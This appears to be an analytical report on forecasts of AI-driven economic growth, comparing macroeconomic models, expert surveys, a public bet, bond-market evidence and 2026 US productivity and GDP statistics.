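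This also explains why the scenarios look so much larger than the 2024 estimates. MIT Stone Center converts the TFP gains into annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points, so TFP grows more slowly in the substantial scenario than Aghion and Bunel predicted. Aghion and Bunel also assumed that AI would do 30 percent of all work, as in the extreme scenario, but they spread the change over a decade, assumed a smaller saving on each task and did not count the extra capital.

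Growth of 15 percent would not last under the model's own assumptions, because AI affects only cognitive work and there is a limit to what that can add. By the model's formula for TFP, AI that did all of today's cognitive work for free would raise TFP about 2.6-fold. That would be an enormous one-time gain, but a lasting increase in the growth rate would also require robots or much faster research.

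### Who would gain

Wages in cognitive jobs fall in the extreme scenario because AI takes over tasks faster than displaced workers can change occupations. A software engineer can't immediately become an electrician. A richer economy also needs more electricians and nurses, so their wages rise by a third.

Whether the loss comes mainly as lower pay or as unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately, pay in cognitive jobs would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed.

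In the extreme scenario, workers as a group gain almost nothing, and all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which is about the same amount as 60 percent of the smaller economy. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare, the American public pension and health insurance programmes for older people.

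These results are sensitive to how easily the economy can add machines and data centres. The model uses a capital supply elasticity of 3, meaning that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. The table shows GDP and the average wage in 2030 under other elasticities, relative to a scenario without AI.

| Supply elasticity | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
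|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4 percent | −1.6 percent | +21.3 percent | −9.2 percent |
| 3 | +8.3 percent | +2.1 percent | +32.4 percent | +9.7 percent |
| 6 | +9.1 percent | +3.7 percent | +37.2 percent | +18.3 percent |
| Unlimited | +10.0 percent | +5.6 percent | +43.3 percent | +30.1 percent |

When capital is scarce, automation raises its price, and its owners keep more of the gain. The average wage can then fall even though output rises. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their figure of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose it because investors worldwide can finance computers, and firms can build data centres in a year or two. If 3 is too high, GDP gains would be smaller and workers would do considerably worse.

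### What the scenarios leave out

The largest omission is physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because they don't model robots. They also leave out recessions, financial crises, government responses, catastrophes and the demand created by building data centres.

Some reviewers thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, or doubted that occupations using AI heavily will shrink at all. Some reviewers thought the modest scenario understates effects already visible in the data.

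The public's expectations are close to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the model on the answers of those who completed every relevant question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. The three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so GDP figures cannot yet show which is most accurate.

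### Simulations of faster automation

*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models how AI becomes more capable instead of assuming its capabilities. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Part of the resulting computing power trains AI. Beyond a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training lets AI do a further fixed share of tasks, until it can do all of them. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers", whose output funds more investment.

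With its default settings, Epoch AI's GATE model predicts that world output will grow 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. The prediction differs from that of Anthropic's model mostly because investment happens faster. Bottlenecks between tasks are not much weaker, since GATE's settings imply an elasticity of about 0.6. In GATE, a single planner knows how valuable automation will be and spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, which is about a quarter of world output and roughly a hundred times actual spending on AI computing.

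Epoch AI then added investor uncertainty to GATE and reduced the rewards for research. Predicted investment in AI was still about 15 percent of world output, far more than investors actually spent. When Epoch AI also prevented displaced workers from changing tasks, growth was 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks, not far from Anthropic's extreme scenario. GATE also overstates growth by assuming AI can do physical work without robots, though it leaves out all progress in other technologies, which has the opposite effect. The model is useful for showing what rapid automation could do, but its failed prediction about investment is a good reason to ignore the dates it predicts.

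*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, compares two possible economies up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work, and growth is about 0.2 percentage points a year above its normal rate. In "Agent World", AI can replace both workers and researchers, and growth averages 4 to 6 percent a year. The model's assumptions almost guarantee that Tool World grows more slowly, because the number of researchers there depends on the human population.

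Sytsma ran many simulations with different inputs. On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, but the median gap was only 2.6 points, because a few simulations had explosive growth. Those simulations also raise the average size of Agent World's economy in 2045, which RAND puts at three to four times that of Tool World. A steady advantage of 2.6 points would make it only about 1.7 times as large. The results depended most on how much computing power an AI agent needs and how much the economy invests in computing.

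In about 2 percent of the simulations, Tool World grew faster, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. When AI made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage reached 25 points or more by 2045. Sytsma assumed that developers solve the safety problems of AI agents and that the transition costs nothing. On those assumptions, giving up Agent World would be worthwhile only if doing so brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP.

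### The estimates compared

Comparisons between these models often mix up their units. AI Frontiers, for example, describes a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu's earlier figure of 0.71 percent and the 18 percent growth in an older scenario of Korinek's. But 0.71 percent is a ten-year total and 18 percent is an annual rate, so the gap is about 250-fold. The table therefore states what each result measures.

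| Model | Horizon | Key assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | AI affects 4.6 percent of GDP | US TFP 0.66 percent higher in total |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | AI affects 30 percent of GDP | TFP growth 0.68 points a year higher |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | Ten years | Usefulness and adoption differ by industry | TFP growth 0.25 to 0.6 points a year higher |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Ten years | Separate gains for 65 industries | US TFP growth up to 0.9 points a year higher |
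| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | AI helps with or does 4 percent of work | US GDP 1.6 percent higher, growing 2.4 percent a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | AI helps with or does 12 percent of work | US GDP 8.3 percent higher, growing 5.4 percent a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | AI helps with or does 30 percent of work | US GDP 32.4 percent higher, growing 15.4 percent a year |
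| Epoch AI, default | 2027 | The world invests about a quarter of its output in AI from 2025 | World output growing 23 percent a year |
| Epoch AI, with obstacles | When AI can do 40 percent of tasks | Investors are uncertain and displaced workers cannot change tasks | World output growing 12 percent a year |
| Sytsma, Tool World | 2045 | AI only assists people | GDP growth 0.2 points a year higher |
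| Sytsma, Agent World | 2045 | AI can replace workers and researchers | GDP growing 4 to 6 percent a year on average |

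## What do economists, forecasters and AI developers expect?

Economists expect American growth of about 2.5 percent a year, slightly more than official projections, while some AI developers talk of 10 percent or more. In a survey published in March 2026, the median economist forecast growth of only about 3.5 percent even if AI outperformed people at most tasks. Interest rates suggest that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within the next decade, but rates can't show whether investors give it a small chance.

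### A survey of five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and the paper adjusts its results for differences in experience and location.

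Respondents forecast growth in total GDP, first based on what they expected to happen and then assuming each of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

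The table shows median forecasts of annual growth, in percent. Brackets show the range between the median 10th- and 90th-percentile forecasts.

| Group | Expected, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
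| Public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

Government and private forecasters typically project GDP growth of 2.0 percent a year for the next few years and 1.7 percent in the long run. Growth per person would be a few tenths of a point below all these figures, so the economists' main forecast is close to the old 2 percent trend.

Economists expected so little change because electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, the population is ageing, and shortages of energy and chips could slow the spread of AI. People who forecast the fastest growth expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study.

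Growth of 3.5 percent is still low for a world with such capable AI. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth of just over 3 percent per person is about halfway between what automation would produce at its past pace and at the computer industry's pace. The economists therefore seem to assume that firms would adopt AI slowly for two decades, even where it works as well and as cheaply as a person. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of past growth rates may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

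Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, the 90th percentile for 2045–49 was 8.4 percent growth. For the AI industry and policy group, it was 10 percent, the highest rate the analysis allowed.

AI has already passed the slow scenario for 2030 in software, since METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours, or more than three working days. The scenarios also cover robots and creative work, so progress could still be slow overall. But higher expectations for AI might hardly change the growth forecasts. People in a related survey in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely, but made much the same economic forecasts.

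### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

Economist Tom Cunningham argues that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about the economics. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 forecasts published since March 2023. In 12 of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. The other two, at 18 and 30 points, assume that AI will eventually be able to do all or nearly all human work. Ege Erdil, lead author of the model behind the 30-point figure, does not expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years. At the low end, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects only 0.15 points a year, partly because it assumes firms will profitably automate just 23 percent of the tasks AI could affect.

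Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

The last figure is so small partly because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one point to growth. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent would therefore add only about 0.13 points to the overall forecast. "Rapid" also has no upper limit, so two economists could have very different AI in mind. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents' written explanations described broadly similar AI.

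The two findings are compatible because Cunningham compared forecasts that start from different assumptions about AI, whereas survey respondents all read the same descriptions. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore settle only part of the dispute.

### What AI developers expect

Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. On 20 January 2026 he also said that very high growth could come with very high unemployment, an unprecedented combination, according to PYMNTS's *Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*. The top of his range is close to the extreme scenario in the paper Anthropic published in September, which the company thinks would probably require self-improving AI as well as rapid adoption.

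Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. One doubling over the decade would require growth of about 7 percent a year, two would require about 15 percent, and a doubling every year would require 100 percent.

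None of these statements comes with a probability, so they are harder to check than the survey's forecasts. They also aren't typical of people who work on AI, whose median forecast for the 2040s was 5.3 percent even with rapid progress.

Developers see new models before anyone else, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or building firms will use them. They also benefit when investors and customers expect a boom. Amodei is more cautious with his own company's money. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) reports his warning that a company could go bankrupt if its growth forecasts are off by just a year.

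Economists know more about how earlier technologies spread, though that history may mislead them if AI can do research. They also risk less embarrassment by predicting growth near the trend than by predicting something unprecedented. AI policy researchers have a professional interest in AI being important. Superforecasters have the best record, but mostly on political and economic questions about the near future. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an essay about an earlier forecasting tournament, notes that there is little evidence that they are as accurate about AI or the distant future.

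### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per capita has risen by at least 15 percent within a year.

If p is the chance of such growth, the fast-growth side breaks even when its average gain equals its average loss:

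p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

This gives p = 20 percent, at which both sides of the equation equal $48,000. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should expect to profit by betting with MacAskill, and anyone who thinks it is lower should bet with Moll. The 20 percent thus lies between the two bettors' views and may not be anyone's forecast. Money might also matter less to MacAskill's side in an economy growing that fast, in which case they would want better odds. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody pays until the bet ends, and the stakes rise with consumer prices, so neither side misses out on interest or gains from inflation.

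The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If GDP per capita fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, that growth of almost 18 percent wouldn't qualify. The threshold is high enough that MacAskill's side would lose even if growth of 10 percent every year from 2027 to 2033 nearly doubled average income. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with total GDP growing 15.4 percent, would barely qualify after subtracting population growth. The surveyed economists would presumably side with Moll, as the blogger does in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

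### The interest-rate test

Investors have far more money at stake. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. People who expect AI to cause human extinction have little reason to save either. In a standard model,

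real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption per person

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at one, impatience at 1 percent and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

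In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the data contain few independent cases, but Chow and colleagues found a similar link using inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in early 2023, real interest rates 30 to 50 years ahead were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning when the 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent.

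Rates have since risen. The ten-year real yield on American government bonds was 2.95 percent in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). With the values above, that still fits growth of about 2 percent. If investors were sure of explosive growth within a few years, the yield should be far higher.

A small chance of explosive growth would be much harder to detect in bond yields. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that, within ten years, AI will either make them so rich that a bond's repayment no longer matters or kill everyone. They would pay about 10 percent less for a ten-year bond, which would raise its yield by only about one percentage point.

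Many other things can raise yields by one point. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real rates, so higher expected inflation is not the main explanation. A JPMorgan Private Bank strategist suggested that investors may expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). But AI companies and governments have also been selling more bonds (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if few investors expected a general boom.

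In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November. But in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) describes how ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points during an AI scare on 15 October, despite reports of unexpectedly high inflation. Neither episode is strong evidence, because other news also moves bond prices.

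Studies of many events find that good news about AI tends to lower yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell most around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. If γ is two, the standard model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year.

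It would be odd for good news about AI to make investors expect slower growth, and the fall in yields has other possible explanations. Investors may have come to see extinction as less likely, or expected AI's gains to go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot. They may also have expected AI to improve public finances, making government bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right.

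Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, which is the real interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news. News about deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise. The data end in 2025, so the study doesn't cover the further increase in 2026.

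Researchers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker (2025) argues that if AI makes future goods much better, a dollar could buy more satisfaction later than now, so people would save more and rates would fall. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) finds that competition to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives could push rates up well in advance.

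Federal Reserve officials also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest because firms will invest more and households will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

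## Do today's statistics show a break in the trend?

American statistics up to the third quarter of 2026 do not show a break. Output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, which is faster than in the 2010s but almost the same as the average since 1947. GDP per capita grew by about 2 percent over the past year, in line with the old trend. Building data centres has raised American GDP slightly. Using AI has probably also raised productivity, but not by enough to stand out in national figures. If growth rose from 2 to 4 percent, it would have to stay there for about five to eight years before economists could be fairly sure that the rise wasn't due to chance.

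### One strong quarter

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December, it raised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. The table compares that quarter with longer periods, using BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figures cover businesses outside farming.

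| Period | Growth of output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9 |

An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent during the quarter, and the revision added only 0.3 percentage points to that. Annual rates make such errors look about four times as large. If statisticians record some output a quarter late, productivity also looks too low in one quarter and too high in the next.

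Revisions of this size are common. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gave the first estimate of productivity growth over the year, which has since been revised to 2.4 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter GDP growth at 1.5 percent, and the current figure is 2.2 percent.

Whether productivity seems to be booming or slumping also depends on which part of the economy you look at. Over the past year, output per hour grew by 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

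The average since late 2019 is much more reliable because it covers almost seven years. Output per hour is now about 5 percent higher than if it had kept growing at the previous business cycle's rate of 1.5 percent a year. This improvement only brings growth back to its long-run average, and growth was faster during the computer revival of 1995 to 2004.

### GDP per capita

U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which raised the first estimate by 0.9 percentage points. The three quarters before that were much weaker. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows quarterly rates from 0.1 to 4.3 percent since the start of 2025.

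Over the four quarters, GDP grew by about 2.2 percent. The population grew by a few tenths of a percent, so GDP per capita rose by just under 2 percent.

Some of the third quarter's growth may not last. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which uses the first estimate, attributes most of the improvement on the previous quarter to inventories, the goods firms have produced but not yet sold. Firms with large inventories often produce less later.

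Productivity grew much more slowly in Europe than in the United States after the pandemic. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao 2026) describes Europe as trying to catch up with the United States and China in AI through industrial policy and investment incentives. European firms can already buy access to the same AI models, so access alone can't explain why American productivity grew faster. If AI were already transforming productivity wherever firms used it, Europe's productivity growth should have sped up somewhat too, even without a construction boom.

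### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building a data centre employs construction workers and electricians now, even if nobody ever uses it. Once the centre is in use, it can let other firms produce more per hour, possibly for many years. Only the second effect could repeat what happened in the takeoff.

Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that planned projects would require an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share of the economy than the United States spent on its canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms. Five technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, increased their combined capital investment from about $97 billion in 2020 to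 more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026.

Most of this money does not add to American GDP, because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company buys $100 million of servers and $90 million of that goes to foreign producers, investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians then subtract the $90 million of imports, so GDP rises by $10 million. They subtract imports because the investment figure includes foreign output, not because imports make the country poorer.

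Furman applies the same reasoning to the whole boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and computing equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its 2015–22 trend. He assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. The import share is about 90 percent for computers but 10 percent for construction. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in extra spending on domestic production.

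He then estimated the boom's effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, which also accounts for changes in jobs, prices and interest rates. GDP was still only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and leads them to spend more, brought the total to 0.6 percent. The boom began in mid-2024, so this amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

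AI investment also partly replaces other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. High interest rates are one likely reason. The economy was already near full employment, so extra demand puts upward pressure on rates. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that weaker housing investment was offsetting the data-centre boom.

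Some commentators give AI investment a much larger role. Estevao wrote in February 2026 that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. Total investment spending would have been, but the effect on American production is much smaller once imports are subtracted. Brown cites a measure of private demand that grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 4.3 percent for GDP. That measure includes spending on imported equipment, so it exaggerates how fast American output is growing.

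Construction also adds to growth only while it is increasing. If data-centre spending rose from 2.5 to 3.6 percent of GDP and three-quarters of the increase went to imports, GDP would rise by less than 0.3 percent. If spending then stayed at 3.6 percent of GDP, it would add nothing more to growth. In Furman's simulation, if the construction boom ended and AI shares stopped gaining, growth would be lower by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

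### Growth from using AI

The most thorough official review of AI's wider effects is a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, published in November 2026. It concludes that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that began before generative AI spread. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter or anything firms did with models released since.

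The effects are clearest close to the AI industry. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and firms that produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Memory chips have become more expensive because data centres need so many of them. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation, and AI has not yet made many other goods cheaper.

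They find small and mixed effects on employment so far. There is some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and workers in a few narrow occupations, but they expect most of the change to come later. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, because they see it as a general-purpose technology.

Other research supports their view of the timing. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) reports that making and using software accounted for about half of American productivity growth and about half of its acceleration after 2017. That acceleration began five years before ChatGPT was released. Federal Reserve research covered in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and to heavier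 use of equipment and labour. Gains from heavier use can't continue indefinitely, because there is a limit to how many hours a firm can run its machines.

The case for a larger AI effect rests mainly on data from the technology industry. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) shows that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics notes that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concludes that AI is contributing a lot to productivity growth. That may be right for software firms, which adopted AI early, but they are a small part of the economy and their productivity was already growing quickly.

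The Kansas City Fed found that productivity across the economy grew by about 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, compared with 1.2 percent in the 2010s. But the industries that contributed least, which produce 64 percent of output, together added nothing to this growth. The gains came from the rest, including retail trade, information and professional services.

Industries where more firms used AI had faster productivity growth, and AI use accounted for about 19 percent of the variation. However, it accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers used AI. Faster productivity growth could also lead to AI use, since successful firms may be quicker to try new technology.

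A rough calculation shows why the national effect is hard to find. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was involved in 5.7 percent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. If people did that work 30 percent faster and used all the saved time to produce more, output per hour would be about 1.7 percent higher in total. Korinek and colleagues' more cautious assumptions about AI use imply a gain of only about 0.25 percent by mid-2026. Ordinary changes in productivity could easily hide a gain of either size spread over two or three years.

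### What the statistics may miss

GDP values most things at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to consumption however useful it is. AI can even lower GDP. If somebody who used to pay an accountant $200 does their own tax return with a free AI model, measured output falls by $200, although the return still gets done.

Statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month in both 2025 and 2026, but the model can do far more in the second year. Unless statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price, measured real consumption of AI stays the same. Nordhaus found a similar error in the measured price of light.

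The error matters less when firms buy AI. If a law firm pays the same price for a better model and handles more cases, the gain still appears in GDP. It is counted under legal services instead of the AI industry, but the total is about right.

National accounts also record investment in AI poorly. They count a server as investment if a firm buys it, but count the same computing power as an ordinary service if the firm rents it from a cloud company. Bontadini and colleagues point out that some of the capital other industries use therefore appears to belong to the software industry, which makes it harder to see how far AI has spread. Estevao adds that companies often count the cost of training a model as a current expense, although the model may earn money for years. GDP then leaves out some of what these companies produce, and this kind of missing investment is behind the J-curve.

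These omissions could hide some growth, but probably not a break in the trend. American GDP is about $33 trillion a year. To hide two extra percentage points of annual growth, the unmeasured benefits would have to increase by about $660 billion every year, or nearly $2,000 per person. After three years, the average American would be receiving almost $6,000 a year in benefits that GDP leaves out. It is hard to believe that free chatbots are already worth that much to the average person. GDP also missed many of the benefits of earlier inventions, so only an increase in the amount it misses would make current growth look too slow compared with the past.

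### Nordhaus's tests

A real break should change more than GDP. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of whether a period of very rapid growth driven by computing is approaching. In the scenario being tested, growth speeds up because cheap machines replace workers, and a rising share of income goes to the machines' owners.

| Test | Evidence in 2026 | Sign of a break? |
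|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (an elasticity above one) | Most estimates are between 0.3 and 0.7 | No |
| Productivity growth is rising | 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, 2.2 percent since 1947 | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Labour's share is the lowest since 1947 | Weak, because the trend is old |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Could point either way | Unclear |
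| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Computing equipment is back to its share of the early 2000s | Weak |
| Productivity growth missing from the statistics is rising | No regular data | Unknown |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now tracks three of his tests, along with measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. It left out the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move in either direction. The ratio would rise if firms built many computers before these raised output, and could later fall if each computer produced enough.

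In July 2026, the lab rated the evidence for a transformation as strong on two of its 12 indicators, mild on four and neutral on six. The neutral indicators included the growth rates of output, labour productivity and TFP. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The lab rates each indicator by first estimating its trend and usual ups and downs from data up to 2019. It then simulates many paths in which the trend stops in 2010 and compares them with what actually happened. An actual value higher than 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one higher than 80 percent counts as mild evidence.

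This method can rate an indicator as strong even if it has only continued an earlier trend. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising before 2019. They are consistent with a slow shift towards an economy that depends more on machines, but they don't show that AI has sped up that shift.

The latest labour share needs the same caution. Workers in American business received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Their share would eventually fall towards zero in Nordhaus's scenario, but it can also fall because firms face less competition or because output jumps before wages catch up. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the past year, which fits any of these explanations.

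### How long would it take to notice 4 percent growth?

Growth varies from year to year even when the trend stays the same. Averaging over more years reduces the effect of this variation, but only slowly, because the typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Four years of data halve the error of a single year, and it takes 16 years to halve it again. A standard statistical formula gives

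years needed = (2.8 × typical yearly variation / rise in growth)²

The number 2.8 gives the test a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The table uses rough values for the American record since 1947, with annual growth typically differing from its average by 1.5 percentage points for output per hour and 2 points for GDP per capita. It rounds up to whole years.

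| New growth rate, up from 2 percent | Years needed, output per hour | Years needed, GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 18 | 32 |
| 4 percent | 5 | 8 |
| 6 percent | 2 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 1 | 1 |

If growth had risen to 4 percent in the middle of 2026, economists would therefore need data up to about 2031 for output per hour, or 2034 for GDP per capita. The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last, but good years tend to cluster during recoveries, so the wait is probably longer. It is longer still if economists choose the starting date after seeing a few good years, because any long series contains some runs of good years by chance.

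Even if the rise was not due to chance, it could be temporary or have a cause other than AI. The revival that began in 1995 ended after about nine years. Better evidence that AI was the cause would be faster TFP growth in industries that use AI but don't produce it, such as insurance or health care, especially if it continued after data-centre spending stopped rising. Similar gains in countries that build few data centres would help rule out the construction boom as the explanation.

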